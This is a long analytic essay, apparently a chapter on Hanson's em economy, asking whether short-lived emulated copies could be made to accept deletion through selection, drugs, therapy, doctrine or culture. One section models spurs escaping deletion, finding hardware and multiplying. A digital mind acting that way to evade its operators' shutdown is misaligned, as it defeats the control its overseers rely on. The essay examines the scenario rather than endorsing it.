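Growth alone is too slow to make a rare temperament universal in the time Hanson allows. *The Age of Em* assumes an economy that doubles every month, which Caplan calls Hanson's "single craziest claim", and gives the whole era a year or two. Suppose two copy families start at the same size, and each grows only by spending its earnings on more copies. The fearful family doubles every month, and the calm one grows a tenth faster because it gets a tenth more from its spurs. After two years the fearful family will have doubled 24 times and the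 calm one about 26.4 times, so the calm family will be about five times as large. But if it had started as 1 percent of the population, it would have reached only about 5 percent by then. For the calm temperament to become universal that quickly, calm families would have to take existing hardware from their rivals, as Shulman expects, or investors would have to see which families were growing faster and move their money to them.

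Governments could forbid the deletion of spurs. Shulman doubts that such laws would last, because a country that allowed deletion might grow so much faster that the others would have to copy it or fall under its influence. His example of a war should also make us hesitate to hope that the calm families win. In it, either side can destroy the other by striking first but will lose 90 percent of its own people to retaliation. Emulations who each care about their own survival would face a 90 percent chance of death, but he argues that for a superorganism this would be no worse than an ordinary day's deletions and replacements.

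The law also affects how strongly competition would favour willingness. Bostrom observes that families who delete themselves willingly have their greatest advantage where nobody may delete an emulation against her will, because a firm with unwilling workers must then pay for their upkeep for ever. If employers may delete whom they like, willing families still save money on guards and supervision, but their advantage is smaller, so selection for spurs who accept deletion would be weakest where spurs had the fewest rights.

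### Hamilton's rule with perfect relatives

Biologists have a simple rule for when evolution favours sacrifice, named after William Hamilton, who published it in 1964. It says that natural selection favours a sacrifice when

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring lost by the one who makes the sacrifice, *b* is the number gained by the one who benefits, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, because a rare gene in one has an even chance of being in the other. A sacrifice for a sibling must therefore do more than twice as much good as harm. For an exact copy, *r* is 1, so the good only has to exceed the harm.

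Deletion passes this test easily if spurs are as useful as Hanson thinks. After a day's work, the lawyer's tired spur could either keep her hardware, sleep and go back to work, or give the hardware to a fresh copy, who would get two or three times as much work out of it. If the family spends its earnings on more copies, it loses one unit and gains two or three by replacing her. With a relatedness of 1, selection favours giving up the hardware. Between full siblings, a gain of two would only break even. Cells in a human body also have a relatedness of 1, apart from new mutations, and huge numbers of them die every day for the good of the body.

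One commenter expected evolved traits to make emulations resist such sacrifices. That conclusion was too hasty, at least when a spur works for its own copy family, because in Hamilton's terms helping a genetically identical relative hardly counts as altruism.

But Hamilton's rule describes which inherited tendencies will spread, not how anyone feels now. Identical twins also have a relatedness of 1, and hardly any twin would call her own death a small matter because her sister will survive. Twins have always been so rare that evolution had little chance to fit people's feelings to them. The lawyer's spur inherits feelings that evolved among parents, siblings and cousins, whose relatedness is at most a half. The rule therefore gives no reason to expect calm in the first generation of spurs, and it gives a reason to expect calm in later generations only if something changes in the meantime.

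Exact copying limits how much calmer about deletion selection can make emulations. Natural selection needs variation, which mutation and sex supply in every generation of animals, but the ten-thousandth copy from the lawyer's template is the same as the first. Once selection has picked the best of the few dozen families that investors happened to scan, it has nothing left to choose between unless engineers add tweaks or the emulations change through experience. Without such changes, if the calmest family is only a little calmer than average, competition will spread that slight calm to all emulations but won't increase it.

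Experience changes people, and an emulation can pass on what she has learned to her copies, which an animal cannot do through its genes. Hanson suspects that members of a million-copy family would try hard to differ from one another. He compares them to twins, who he says differ more when they live together than when they grow up apart. So family members would vary somewhat, and new templates could come from those who handled deletion best.

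A spur, or short-lived copy, who learns to face her ending calmly can't pass that calm on, because she is deleted along with everything she learned. Selection can act on her only through the template she was copied from, much as it shapes sterile worker ants through the queen. A family of copies prospers if its spurs finish their work, keep their secrets and stop when they should. If two templates produce spurs who do all this equally well, competition favors neither template, even if one produces calm spurs and the other terrified ones.

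Hamilton's rule favors copies that care about one another, and the originals have their own reasons to want this without waiting for evolution. Shulman considers a woman who cares only about her own future selves, and who knows that tomorrow she will be two people she cares about equally. If each of the two cares only for herself, they may waste what she leaves them on fighting each other. So even she has a selfish reason to want her copies to care about one another as much as about themselves, and to seek training before she is copied that would make them do so. Shulman doesn't think it matters how the copies come to accept deletion. One might believe that she survives in the others, while another might think she will die but that her replacement will do more good. He expects the best candidates to combine several such motives with a talent for the work.

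### The ones that get away

In one way, selection favours the spurs who do mind. A spur who stops at six o'clock leaves no copies, while a spur who escapes and finds a computer to run on can make as many as she can afford. A copy family with a thousand lawyers, each using eight spurs a day, makes nearly three million spurs in a year of the lawyers' own time. If one in a million escapes, about three will escape in that year. An escaped spur is as good a lawyer as the original, so she can earn her rent. If her copies doubled every month along with Hanson's economy, she would have about four thousand descendants after one calendar year and nearly 17 million after two.

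Something similar happens in the body, where a cell that stops responding to the signals to die can grow into a tumour even though its relatedness to its neighbours is almost 1. Cancer usually takes years because a line of cells has to collect several mutations. Spurs don't live that long, and each one starts from the same template. Shulman considers this an advantage of short lives, since members of a superorganism can agree to deletion after a limited time, before their values drift. The longer-lived originals would still be subject to drift.

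Exact copying also reduces the danger in a way that has no parallel in the body. If a spur escapes because somebody left a door open, she isn't by nature more rebellious than the millions who stopped on time, any of whom might have done the same. Her copies won't be more rebellious by nature either, but they will remember deciding to run and the relief of finding themselves still alive at seven. If one of them later makes spurs to review eight contracts, those spurs will start their day with that memory.

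## Could drugs remove the fear?

Selection can only copy calm that somebody already has, but a drug might produce more of it. Doctors have looked for such a drug to help seriously ill patients. Talking therapies for distress about dying bring only modest benefits, according to *Psychedelic-Assisted Interventions in Palliative Care* (2026). The most promising alternative so far is psilocybin, the psychedelic in magic mushrooms.

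### Psilocybin and cancer

In *Psilocybin produces substantial and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety* (2016), Griffiths, Johnson and colleagues studied 51 anxious or depressed patients with life-threatening cancer. Each patient had two sessions about five weeks apart, one with a high dose of psilocybin and one with a dose low enough to serve as a placebo, in random order. Beforehand, each patient spent about eight hours with the two staff members who would sit with them. During the sessions, patients lay on a couch with an eye mask and listened to music through headphones, and nobody told them to think about their cancer.

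One of the questionnaires measured death acceptance, meaning an absence of anxiety about death. Both groups started at 28 or 29 points. Five weeks after the first session, the patients who had taken the high dose averaged 36 and the others 29, a gap of about one standard deviation. The others caught up after their own high dose, and six months later both groups were still at about 35 or 36, but by then the trial had no untreated patients to compare them with. On a second questionnaire, about positive attitudes to death, the groups didn't differ significantly after the first session.

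Ross, Bossis and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid and sustained symptom reduction following psilocybin treatment for anxiety and depression*, got a weaker result for fear of death. They gave 29 cancer patients psychotherapy and either psilocybin or niacin, a vitamin that makes the skin flush, and swapped the treatments after seven weeks. General anxiety fell a lot. Just before the swap, 58 percent of the psilocybin patients had at least halved their score on one anxiety scale, compared with 14 percent of the niacin patients. But scores on Templer's death anxiety questionnaire didn't fall significantly, either after two weeks or at the last check, six months after the second dose. Attitudes to death had improved by then, but the researchers compared psilocybin-first patients at six months with niacin-first patients at two weeks, so time alone may explain some of the difference.

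The two trials may disagree because they were small, or because their patients answered different questions. A patient can come to accept that she will die and still tick "true" beside "I am very much afraid to die". A spur could likewise accept that it will be deleted and still report being afraid.

### How long does it last?

Fifteen of Ross's patients answered questions again years later. *Confronting mortality* (Cohorst and Kajonius, 2026) calculates that after four and a half years their death anxiety was 2.7 standard deviations below where it had started. Such a large change is hard to reconcile with the original finding of no significant fall. All of these patients had taken psilocybin by then, so there was again no comparison group. They had also survived a life-threatening cancer for more than four years, which would make many people less anxious about death.

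Other recent results are mostly about mood. *Psychedelic-Assisted Therapies for Psychosocial Symptoms in Cancer* describes a trial of 30 cancer patients with major depression. After a single dose, 80 percent of them had depression scores that fell by at least half and stayed down through the eighth week. *Single dose of psilocybin provides lasting relief from depression and anxiety* (Hedrih, 2025), an article on the news site PsyPost, reports a two-year follow-up of similar patients, in which half had kept the reduction in depression and 43 percent the reduction in anxiety. Fred Hutch's *A group retreat model for psilocybin therapy in cancer care* (2026) addresses the fear of death more directly. At eight retreats, 52 people with incurable cancer took psilocybin in groups of up to eight. They reported less distress about death afterwards, and their improvements in anxiety and depression lasted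 at least six months. All of them took the drug, so it is unclear how much they would have improved from the three-day mountain retreat alone.

A Swedish trial had a comparison group for a full year, though its patients had depression rather than cancer. *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression* (2026) followed 17 people who took psilocybin and 18 who took niacin. Hedrih (2026), in *A single dose of psilocybin eased depression within days*, reports that the psilocybin patients rated themselves better for more than three months, but that the niacin group had largely caught up by one year. This should make us cautious about the long follow-ups without a comparison group.

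Cohorst and Kajonius also combined eight studies of psychedelics and death anxiety and found an average improvement of 0.70 standard deviations. The improvement is measured against participants' own earlier scores, and only 86 of the roughly 3,000 participants came from clinical studies. Most of the rest answered surveys about past experiences. The largest survey, with 2,259 people, recruited only those who said an experience had changed their beliefs about death, so it was almost certain to find a change. The smaller clinical studies are less encouraging. Eight Canadian cancer patients who took psilocybin had the same attitudes to death afterwards as before, and one felt substantially worse in general. Seventeen people with life-threatening illnesses who took MDMA had no significant drop in death anxiety.

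A larger trial is under way. *Psilocybin therapy for anxiety and depression in advanced cancer patients* describes a plan to randomly assign 200 people to psilocybin or a placebo. The National Cancer Institute's *Psilocybin-Assisted Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Psychiatric and Existential Distress* lists fear of death among the problems the trial targets. UCHealth's *Can psilocybin help patients with advanced cancer?* (2025) calls it the largest trial of its kind in the United States.

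### Patients can usually tell

The main weakness of these trials is that patients can guess whether they got the drug, and enrolling more patients won't fix that. A placebo is useful when patients don't know whether they got it, because hope then affects both groups equally. But a full dose of psilocybin makes people weep, see visions and lose their sense of time, so patients who experience none of this can guess that they got the placebo. If patients on the drug improve because they expect to, and patients on the placebo feel worse because they are disappointed, the drug will look more effective than it is.

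Griffiths and colleagues tried to disguise the dose by telling patients and staff that every session would involve psilocybin, that the dose could range from very low to high, and that people's reactions vary a lot. After each session, the staff guessed the dose by marking a ten-centimetre line. Their marks averaged 7.0 for the high dose and 1.7 for the low one. They guessed wrong in about one session in eight at each dose, so the disguise usually failed. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that niacin was a poor disguise too.

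The Griffiths trial suggests that hope doesn't fully explain the change in patients' feelings about death. After the low dose, their depression scores fell by a third, presumably because of the attention and the expectation of help, but their death acceptance rose by only a point. Whatever lifted their mood did little for their feelings about death, which changed only after the high dose. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a patient who suspected she had taken almost nothing may have expected little until the next session.

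Hope can bias observers too. *A scoping review of the effects of serotonergic psychedelics* describes an early trial of DPT, a related drug, in people dying of cancer. The therapists thought their patients had become less afraid of death, but independent raters didn't find this.

The cancer patients had volunteered for treatment because they were suffering and wanted to feel better. A lawyer whose employer wants her to mind deletion less may not have the same hope. Her employer might not care whether a spur's calm came from a drug or from hope, as long as she was calm when she was deleted, but if hope produced some of the patients' calm, the drug may work less well on her.

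### Drugs that only quiet the alarm

Psilocybin is supposed to change how a person sees death. The more usual drugs leave her opinion of it alone.

Benzodiazepines, the family that includes midazolam, strengthen the effect of GABA, the main chemical that brain cells use to reduce one another's activity. A small dose eases worry and tension. The person can still talk and reason, but she is slower and misses things. A larger dose makes her drowsy and may stop her forming memories, and an even larger dose puts her to sleep. Griffiths and colleagues describe the evidence for benzodiazepines and antidepressants in distressed cancer patients as limited and conflicting. They add that doctors generally recommend benzodiazepines only for short periods because of side effects and withdrawal, though a spur who exists for eight hours would not live long enough to go through withdrawal.

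Opioids such as morphine relieve pain and breathlessness. They also make the brain respond less to carbon dioxide, which dulls the suffocation alarm. They are very useful for dying humans but would help a spur much less, because her deletion needn't involve pain or breathlessness. They might still give her some contentment, along with drowsiness.

When nothing else relieves a dying patient, doctors can sedate her until she no longer notices her distress, and sometimes they keep her asleep until she dies. Sedation this deep removes fear by removing experience, which deletion would do anyway. Suppose an operator puts the lawyer's spur to sleep at ten to six and deletes her at six. Falling asleep is the last thing she experiences, so if she dreaded six o'clock before, she now has reason to dread ten to six. The operator could delete her then and save ten minutes of computing. Sedation might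 still help a little, because falling asleep is gradual and people do it every night without alarm, although they expect to wake up.

| | Fear | Thought | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzodiazepine, small dose | Less worry and alarm | Slower and less attentive | Possible, but with more mistakes |
| Opioid | Less distress from pain and breathlessness | Often drowsy | Possible at a low, steady dose |
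| Deep sedation | None | None | None |
| Psilocybin, during the session | May fall or rise | Far from ordinary | None |
| Psilocybin, weeks later | Lower in some trials | Apparently normal | Probably possible |

### A drug without a molecule

An emulation has no bloodstream to carry a drug and no liver to break it down, but she doesn't need either. What matters to a brain cell is what the drug does to its receptors, the proteins through which it detects chemical signals. In the simplest case, the share of receptors that a drug occupies is

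share occupied = *C* / (*C* + *K*)

where *C* is the concentration of the drug around the cell and *K* is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. A doctor can only influence *C*, by choosing a dose and waiting. An engineer can skip the concentration and set the share directly, or simply change what the model cell does in response. To imitate midazolam, she would make every cell with the right receptors react more strongly to GABA. To imitate psilocybin, she would make the cells with serotonin 2A receptors behave as if the drug had activated them.

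In the Griffiths trial, the effects of psilocybin took 30 to 60 minutes to appear, peaked after an hour and a half to three hours, and faded over the rest of the session. A simulated dose would have no such delays and could start acting at one step of the computation and stop at the next. The spur's mind would take longer to settle than her receptors, though, because she would still be in the middle of whatever thought the drug had started, and she would remember it.

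Engineers could also do things that no pill can, such as applying the change only in the amygdala, which would be a reversible version of S.M.'s brain damage. Doctors have to adjust the dose for each patient, and benzodiazepines occasionally make someone agitated instead of calm. But once engineers had found a dose that suited the lawyer, it would suit every spur from the same template, at least at the start of the day.

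All this assumes that the emulation models receptors. A wiring map doesn't show which receptors each cell has, and engineers might get a working emulation by fitting a rule to each cell's overall behaviour, with no separate term for receptors that they could adjust to simulate a drug. A simulated drug would also put the model in conditions that ordinary work had never tested. Emulations that think normally when sober might not react to psilocybin as people do, so the first simulated doses would test the model's accuracy as much as the drug's effect on fear.

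### Treating the template once

The operator could treat the lawyer before making spurs of her. The operator would save her, then take one copy through the preparation, the session and the weeks that follow. Shulman's method is to copy workers at their most productive. Here, the operator could ask the copy at intervals how she feels about deletion and save her when she minds it least. All later spurs would start from that state. At a thousand times human speed, a seven-hour session takes 25 seconds and the following five weeks take about 50 minutes.

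This would solve two problems with treating human patients. Therapy takes many hours, and its benefit can fade. Fred Hutch puts the therapists' time at up to 30 hours for a single patient, but a template that produces three thousand spurs in a year would need about 36 seconds of it per spur. The Swedish patients lost their advantage within a year, but that wouldn't matter for spurs, because each one would start at the calmest moment and end by six o'clock.

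The lawyer's calm may fade over time, and if she keeps making spurs from her current state each morning, it will fade in them too. If she uses the saved template instead, each spur will have to spend part of her day catching up on last week's clients, so the template suits work that rarely changes.

It is also unclear how much calmer the drugs would make a spur. The patients in the two 2016 trials were anxious or depressed when they started, and some of their improvement may have only brought them back to where a healthy person already is. A lawyer in good spirits has less room to improve. Most of the patients in the Griffiths trial also weren't as close to death as a spur, which will be deleted by evening. Doctors expected only about a quarter of them to die of their cancer within two years.

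The treatment might change more than her fear. *The Emergence of Psilocybin in Psychiatry and Neuroscience* describes a pooled analysis of 79 patients in which hostility fell along with anxiety and depression. An employer would welcome the drop in hostility, since S.M. shows that a person without fear can still be angry. But Cohorst and Kajonius describe interviews with 13 cancer patients who had taken psilocybin, in which the patients also described revising their priorities in life. A lawyer who did so might no longer want to review contracts.

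### A dose at ten to six

The other plan is to drug only the spur and leave the template unchanged. The spur works all day with a clear head and sends her summary, and at ten to six the operator switches on a simulated benzodiazepine. She no longer needs to notice dull liability clauses, so it doesn't matter that the drug slows her down or would keep her from remembering these minutes later. Ten minutes is about 2 percent of an eight-hour day.

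Psilocybin would be a bad choice for a spur. In the Griffiths trial, staff saw an episode of anxiety in 26 percent of the high-dose sessions, compared with 15 percent of the low-dose ones, and they saw psychological discomfort in 32 percent of the high-dose sessions. Those patients had hours to come through it, with two people beside them, but a spur might be deleted while its distress was at its worst.

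A late dose of a benzodiazepine should work well against alarm, if emulations react to it as people do, but it would come too late for the dread she may have felt since lunch. Knowing that the dose is coming could ease that dread, as some people who have panic attacks feel safer carrying a tablet, even if they never take it. Or she might keep watching the clock, waiting for the dose at ten to six. Giving her small doses throughout the day would cover the afternoon, but it could make her worse at reviewing contracts.

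The drug also takes effect just when a spur who had changed her mind would want to object, and a drowsy spur objects less. This helps the employer and gives the lawyer a reason to ask at breakfast exactly what she is agreeing to.

### Less afraid, but of what?

To experience her ending as forgetting, a spur must feel no alarm and also look forward to the original's evening as her own. Benzodiazepines can provide only the calm. A nervous airline passenger who takes one may relax, but she hasn't learned anything about whether the plane is safe. Similarly, a spur could sit calmly minutes before her deletion, still sure that she is about to end and that somebody else will live that evening.

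Psychedelics might reach the other part, because they seem to change what some people believe about death and the self. The cancer patients in the interview study described moving from feeling separate to feeling connected. Cohorst and Kajonius also discuss the idea that psychedelics temporarily loosen fixed assumptions, so that new ones can form. If one of the lawyer's fixed assumptions is that she ends where her body ends, a session might loosen it enough for her to count the original as herself.

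The evidence that these drugs reduce fear by changing beliefs is weak. In the Griffiths trial, patients who had a stronger mystical experience, with feelings of unity and of being outside time, tended to gain more death acceptance (a correlation of 0.38). But the correlation was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the intensity of the drug's effects. In a study of 54 regular ayahuasca users, about half had experienced their own death during a session. These users had a stronger sense of transcending death than the others but scored no lower on death anxiety, which suggests that beliefs and fear can change separately.

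The beliefs that do change may also be the wrong ones to support the forgetting view. Another study found less death anxiety in 54 ayahuasca users than in 53 people who didn't take it, and traced the difference to the users' greater acceptance that nothing lasts. The users may have been like that before they tried ayahuasca. Even if the drug did it, a spur who accepts that nothing lasts has accepted that she is ending. She might be calm, which could be nearly all an employer wants, but she would still see deletion as a death she can bear rather than as something like forgetting a party. Feeling at one with the universe also wouldn't make her look forward to the original's future as her own.

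A copy family could try to steer the experience. Griffiths and colleagues think that expectations play a large part in these drugs' effects, and their staff encouraged patients to "trust, let go and be open". The lawyer could spend her eight hours of preparation talking about her spurs as parts of herself, and she might come out of the session feeling that they are. She might equally come out convinced that every spur's afternoon was precious, and refuse to make another.

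## Could training or upbringing remove the fear?

A copy family could try to change how the lawyer sees her spurs without drugs, by sending her to a therapist or teaching her a doctrine about the self. It could also raise emulated children to take copying for granted. As with psilocybin, the family would need to treat only the template, so even a method that took years would be practical if it worked.

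### Coffins and obituaries

In *The effects of psychosocial interventions on death anxiety*, Menzies, Zuccala and colleagues (2018) combined 15 randomised trials of therapy and education about death. On average, the interventions lowered death anxiety by 0.45 standard deviations compared with control groups. Most of the benefit seems to have come from cognitive behaviour therapy, in which a therapist helps people question frightening beliefs and face what they avoid. It lowered death anxiety by 1.7 standard deviations, while the other therapies lowered it by only 0.20, too little to distinguish from no effect. According to *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19*, the most effective programmes centred on graded exposure, in which people face their fears in steps, starting with the mildest.

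An effect of 1.7 would leave the average treated person less afraid than about 95 percent of untreated people, which is hard to believe. NEJM Journal Watch notes that only five of the trials used cognitive behaviour therapy, and that the participants ranged from students and nurses to people with cancer or HIV. Menzies and colleagues rated most of the trials low in quality. Small, low-quality trials tend to overestimate effects, so the true effect is probably much smaller.

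Seriously ill people do seem to benefit, though. *Effects of different psychosocial interventions on death anxiety in patients* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared treatments across 15 trials with 926 patients and found a significant benefit from a hospice therapy that also works on people's beliefs. *Application of the end-of-life demands card game and mindfulness-based cancer recovery program* describes a trial with 77 people who had advanced lung cancer. Half spent six weeks on mindfulness training and a card game about their wishes for the end of life. Their average death anxiety score fell from 6.56 to 3.16, while the control group's fell only from 6.71 to 6.15. The patients almost certainly knew which group they were in, so hope may explain some of the difference, as it may in the psilocybin trials.

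*Existential Approaches and Cognitive Behavior Therapy* (Heidenreich, Noyon and colleagues, 2021) lists forms that exposure to death has taken, including writing a will, reading obituaries, resting in a coffin, watching cremations and picturing one's own body decaying. It isn't clear why any of this should help, and Heidenreich and colleagues can't say why a coffin would become less threatening with practice. Someone with a phobia of spiders overestimates the chance of a bite and corrects the estimate by spending time near spiders that don't bite. But a person who expects to die hasn't overestimated anything. Perhaps people get used to the images while their opinion of death stays the same.

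A therapist could correct some mistaken beliefs the lawyer's spur might have, such as that deletion will hurt or that her work will vanish with her. Her belief that she will experience nothing after six is harder to classify as a mistake. On the forgetting view, that belief is mistaken and causes all her fear, so a therapist who shared the view could treat the fear like a fear of spiders. A therapist who thought the belief was true could only help her get used to it.

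### The monks who feared annihilation

A doctrine might remove the fear of death, although therapy can't. Buddhist philosophers have long held that people fear death because they wrongly believe in a lasting self, and Parfit thought that giving up this belief should make death matter less. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested the idea on Tibetan monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus and Americans. They expected the monastics to be the least afraid.

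The monastics had learned the doctrine. Every one of them rated their connection to the person they would become in five years at 0 on a scale from 0 to 100. Ninety-five percent said they coped with the prospect of death by reflecting that no self stays the same over time.

Participants then rated statements about why dying within a year would frighten them. The monastics averaged 5.74 out of 7 on the four statements about the destruction of the self, while the other groups averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. Thirty Buddhist scholars, answering as they thought a good Buddhist should, averaged 2.23. The researchers also asked people to imagine a medicine that could give them six more months of life or give a stranger more time. Seventy-two percent of the monastics would keep it even if the stranger stood to gain more than five years, compared with at most 34 percent of any other group. Nichols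 and colleagues take this as a sign that the questionnaire result wasn't a fluke.

Only the monastics' fear of annihilation stood out. Their overall fear of death was no higher than that of most other groups. The doctrine clearly hadn't done what its teachers promised, but the comparison doesn't show that it made the monastics more afraid, since people who already worry about annihilation may be more likely to enter a monastery.

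The lay groups provide a second, perhaps fairer test, because their lives differ less from other people's. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese believed far less in an unchanging core self than Americans did (about 3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.45), but they feared the destruction of the self about as much. Garfield, Nichols and colleagues ask in *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* whether growing up in a Buddhist culture changes a person's attitude to death. It made no detectable difference on this measure of fear.

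Nichols and colleagues suspect that memory and foresight sustain the sense of self regardless of what a person believes. Someone who remembers her first kiss feels that it happened to her, even if she is sure no self lasts that long. They also suggest that the doctrine may have removed the monastics' belief in a self that passes from one life to the next but left their sense of a self within this one. Death would then threaten the only self they still felt they had.

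The forgetting view gives a spur a survivor to identify with, whereas the monastics' doctrine says that there was never anyone to survive. Their fear therefore doesn't imply that a spur who held the forgetting view would be more afraid, only that she could hold it sincerely and be no less afraid. By six o'clock she remembers an afternoon that the original doesn't, and if Nichols and colleagues are right, such memories make a person feel that a life is hers.

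### Years of meditation

None of these monastics were long-term meditators. Buddhist philosophers distinguish belief in a self, which argument can correct, from an inborn grasping at the self, which they think only prolonged meditation can loosen. The monastics may have stopped believing in a self without having meditated enough to loosen the grasping.

Dor-Ziderman, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Training the embodied self in its impermanence*, tested 38 experienced meditators on the 2019 task, in which the brain's surprise signal had disappeared when a participant's own face came up with a death word. In the meditators, the signal appeared. The researchers interpret this as acceptance of death, and conclude that the brain's tendency to connect death only with other people isn't hard-wired. Meditators whose responses were more accepting also had more pleasant experiences of their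 sense of self dissolving. The response was not related to how deep those experiences went, according to a report on the wider project, *Understanding the brain mechanisms of death-denial for fostering mindfulness-based existential resilience*.

The meditators had already chosen to practise for years, so they may have differed from other people before they started. The report says that studies following people over time are still needed. Fifty people who had never meditated did the same task, and their defences against the thought of death had collapsed too. The report attributes this to the prolonged terror of the Covid-19 pandemic. If peace of mind and months of terror can both weaken the brain's denial of death, an employer who finds no denial in a spur learns very little about whether it is calm.

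People's reported fear of death can also differ from their brain responses. In the study of ayahuasca users, Dor-Ziderman and colleagues found that the users reported less fear of death than the meditators did, but their brain responses still showed the usual denial. If that holds for emulations, an employer would have to decide whether to train for lower reported fear or for a change in the underlying response.

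Shorter training seems to change at least what people report. *Embracing change* cites a randomised trial of brief mindfulness practices, *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* (Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues, 2022), as evidence that such practice reduces the fear of death that people report. *Contemplative Practice and Responses to Mortality Salience* describes experiments in which one short meditation session stopped reminders of death from making people more defensive about their beliefs. But *Many Labs 4* found little sign of that defensiveness in people who hadn't meditated, so its absence in those who had is weak evidence that meditation prevented it.

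Mattiussi and Tressoldi, in *Advanced Meditators' Meaning, Sense, and Emotions Related to the End of Life*, interviewed 45 people with long experience of meditation. The most common view, held by 40 percent, was that consciousness continues after death. About 29 percent saw death as a natural process to accept without fear. Fewer than 7 percent thought that consciousness stops, compared with 23 percent of the general population. Some of the meditators' calm may therefore come from expecting to survive death. A spur could adopt the same belief and expect her consciousness to continue somewhere after her deletion. That would comfort her, but she wouldn't be expecting to live on as the original.

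### Dying for the group

Armies can use soldiers who are afraid, as long as they fight anyway, and they rely heavily on loyalty to get them to. The psychologist William Swann studies an extreme form of loyalty called identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group. He measures it with pictures of two circles, a small one for the person and a large one for the group. Fully fused people pick the picture in which the small circle lies inside the large one. They still feel strongly that they are individuals, but they treat an attack on the group as an attack on themselves. In experiments in Spain, people who were fused with their country were more likely than others to say they would throw themselves in front of a runaway trolley to save fellow Spaniards.

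Saying so on a questionnaire carries no risk. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, Swann and others surveyed men who had actually risked their lives in the Libyan uprising of 2011. Men who had fought at the front were more likely than men in support roles to feel closer to their battalion than to their families. Whitehouse thinks fusion often grows out of painful experiences that people share and come to see as part of who they are.

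On that account, a copy family should be more closely fused than any group before it, since its members share every painful memory up to the moment of copying. But this is an inference from battalions, where soldiers saw one another under fire. The lawyer's spurs didn't go through her divorce together, because only one woman was there and each of them remembers being her. That might bind them more tightly than any battalion, or it might leave them with no reason to be grateful to each other.

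Loyalty strong enough to make people die can still leave them afraid of death. Near the end of the Second World War, the Japanese military sent pilots to crash their planes into enemy ships. Some of them were drafted university students, who had grown up with schoolbooks that praised death for the emperor and had then gone through brutal military training. The anthropologist Emiko Ohnuki-Tierney has studied the diaries that some of these students left. They read a great deal of philosophy and literature, partly in search of a reason to die. One of them, a Christian called Hayashi Ichizō, wrote that he couldn't honestly say he wanted to die for the emperor. He found it easy to discuss death in the abstract, as philosophers do, but real death frightened him. He flew his mission in April 1945.

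Students who kept thoughtful diaries were probably more troubled than the average pilot, since men who felt no conflict had less reason to write about it. The pilots also had very little freedom to refuse. Still, it would be hard to design a more thorough upbringing for self-sacrifice, and it reliably got them to fly but did not reliably remove their fear. That might be enough for an employer who only needs spurs to stop at six, but it falls well short of getting spurs to accept the forgetting view.

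### When life is cheap

In *Ems Like Alters?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson begins his case for cultural change by listing practices that people with ordinary personalities have accepted in poor societies, including mass slavery, genocide and the killing of old people who could no longer work. He argues that farming would have repelled hunters and industrial life would have repelled farmers, but that the groups that adopted each new way of life did so well that they displaced or converted the rest. As he puts it, "When life is cheap, death is cheap as well." Because culture can change within a lifetime, his argument doesn't depend on competition between families slowly selecting calmer people.

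Hanson's main example is the treatment of people with several separate personalities, which psychiatrists call alters. He thinks alters meet nearly every proposed standard for deserving moral respect, since each has its own memories, beliefs and values. Yet therapists try to end them as fast as they can, he says, and the public doesn't mind. He thinks people don't mourn alters because they are easy to create and usually make the patient less productive. He expects a copy family to treat its many copies the same way.

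The example is less clear than Hanson makes it. Therapists usually describe their aim as integration, in which the personalities join into one person who keeps all their memories, and many warn against trying to get rid of any personality. Integration resembles merging a spur back into the original, but the spur deleted at six o'clock is never merged.

Even if Hanson were right about the therapy, his examples all show people accepting someone else's end. The public accepts the loss of alters, slave owners accepted the deaths of slaves, and the young accepted the deaths of the old. To learn whether culture can make people accept their own endings, we would have to ask the alters, and therapists report that some of them resist integration because they think they will die. So the argument supports Hanson's forecast about originals quite well. If deleting spurs is profitable, originals will probably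 come to find it normal, just as people have found worse things normal. But the argument gives us much less reason to think that spurs will accept their own deletion.

Hanson has a possible answer. A spur, unlike a slave, was the original that morning, so she still holds the original's views about deleting spurs when she finds the contract on the desk. But a slave owner who woke up as a slave would also still hold his old opinions about slavery. He would probably give them up within the day, and a spur might change her mind too.

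Growing up among copies might shape how emulations feel about deletion more deeply than opinions they form as adults. Heidenreich and colleagues note that human children start to learn in their first ten years that they will die, some as young as three. Emulated children could learn about deletion at the same age, from adults who talked about it as casually as bedtime. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, with younger people scanned later because they learn more easily. He expects children to be rare throughout, but a few would be enough, since one of them could grow up to be copied into a million workers. However, apart from some retired spurs, the adults who taught them would never have faced deletion themselves.

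### A thousand spurs later

The lawyer has the same gap in her own experience. There is no experimental evidence on how that gap would affect her, so the rest of the argument relies on reasoning about how copying works.

By the time the lawyer has made a thousand spurs, at eight a day, she has agreed to copying on 125 mornings. Each time, the operator copied her and she found that she was still the original. Repetition like this calms people. Someone who has made a hundred parachute jumps is usually less frightened than someone making her first, and the lawyer is by now very relaxed about being copied. But she has only practised being the original, and has never experienced being a spur that faces deletion.

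A simple rule shows how misleading her experience is. If something has happened on all of *n* occasions, and we know nothing else about it, a standard estimate of the chance that it will happen next time is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With *n* = 125, this gives a chance of about 99 percent that she will be the original again. Yet after the next copying, nine people will remember those 125 mornings, and only one of them will be the original. Philosophers disagree about what she should expect beforehand, but afterwards the other eight will expect to have dinner, out of the same well-founded habit as the original, and they will be wrong.

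The lawyer knows all this. She can do the arithmetic and read what earlier spurs wrote to her. She could also ask each spur to add a few honest lines about its afternoon, like Parfit's letter under the razor. Those lines would give her information, and might reassure her if they were cheerful. But information may not remove her fear, just as a person can read many accounts of parachute jumps and still freeze at the door.

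### Saving the spur at six

An operator could fill the gap by saving a spur instead of deleting it. She runs the lawyer's spur until its scheduled deletion, then stops it and saves its state as the new template. Every later spur would remember an afternoon as a spur, including watching the clock reach six. The operator could repeat this as often as she liked. At a thousand times human speed, a hundred such days and the nights between them would take under two and a half hours.

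This would be a better rehearsal than anything a therapist can arrange. Someone resting in a coffin knows that she can climb out, and her body isn't doing what a dying body does. But a spur that is saved can have exactly the same experiences as one that is deleted, up to the last step of the computation, so the rehearsal includes everything a deleted spur would feel.

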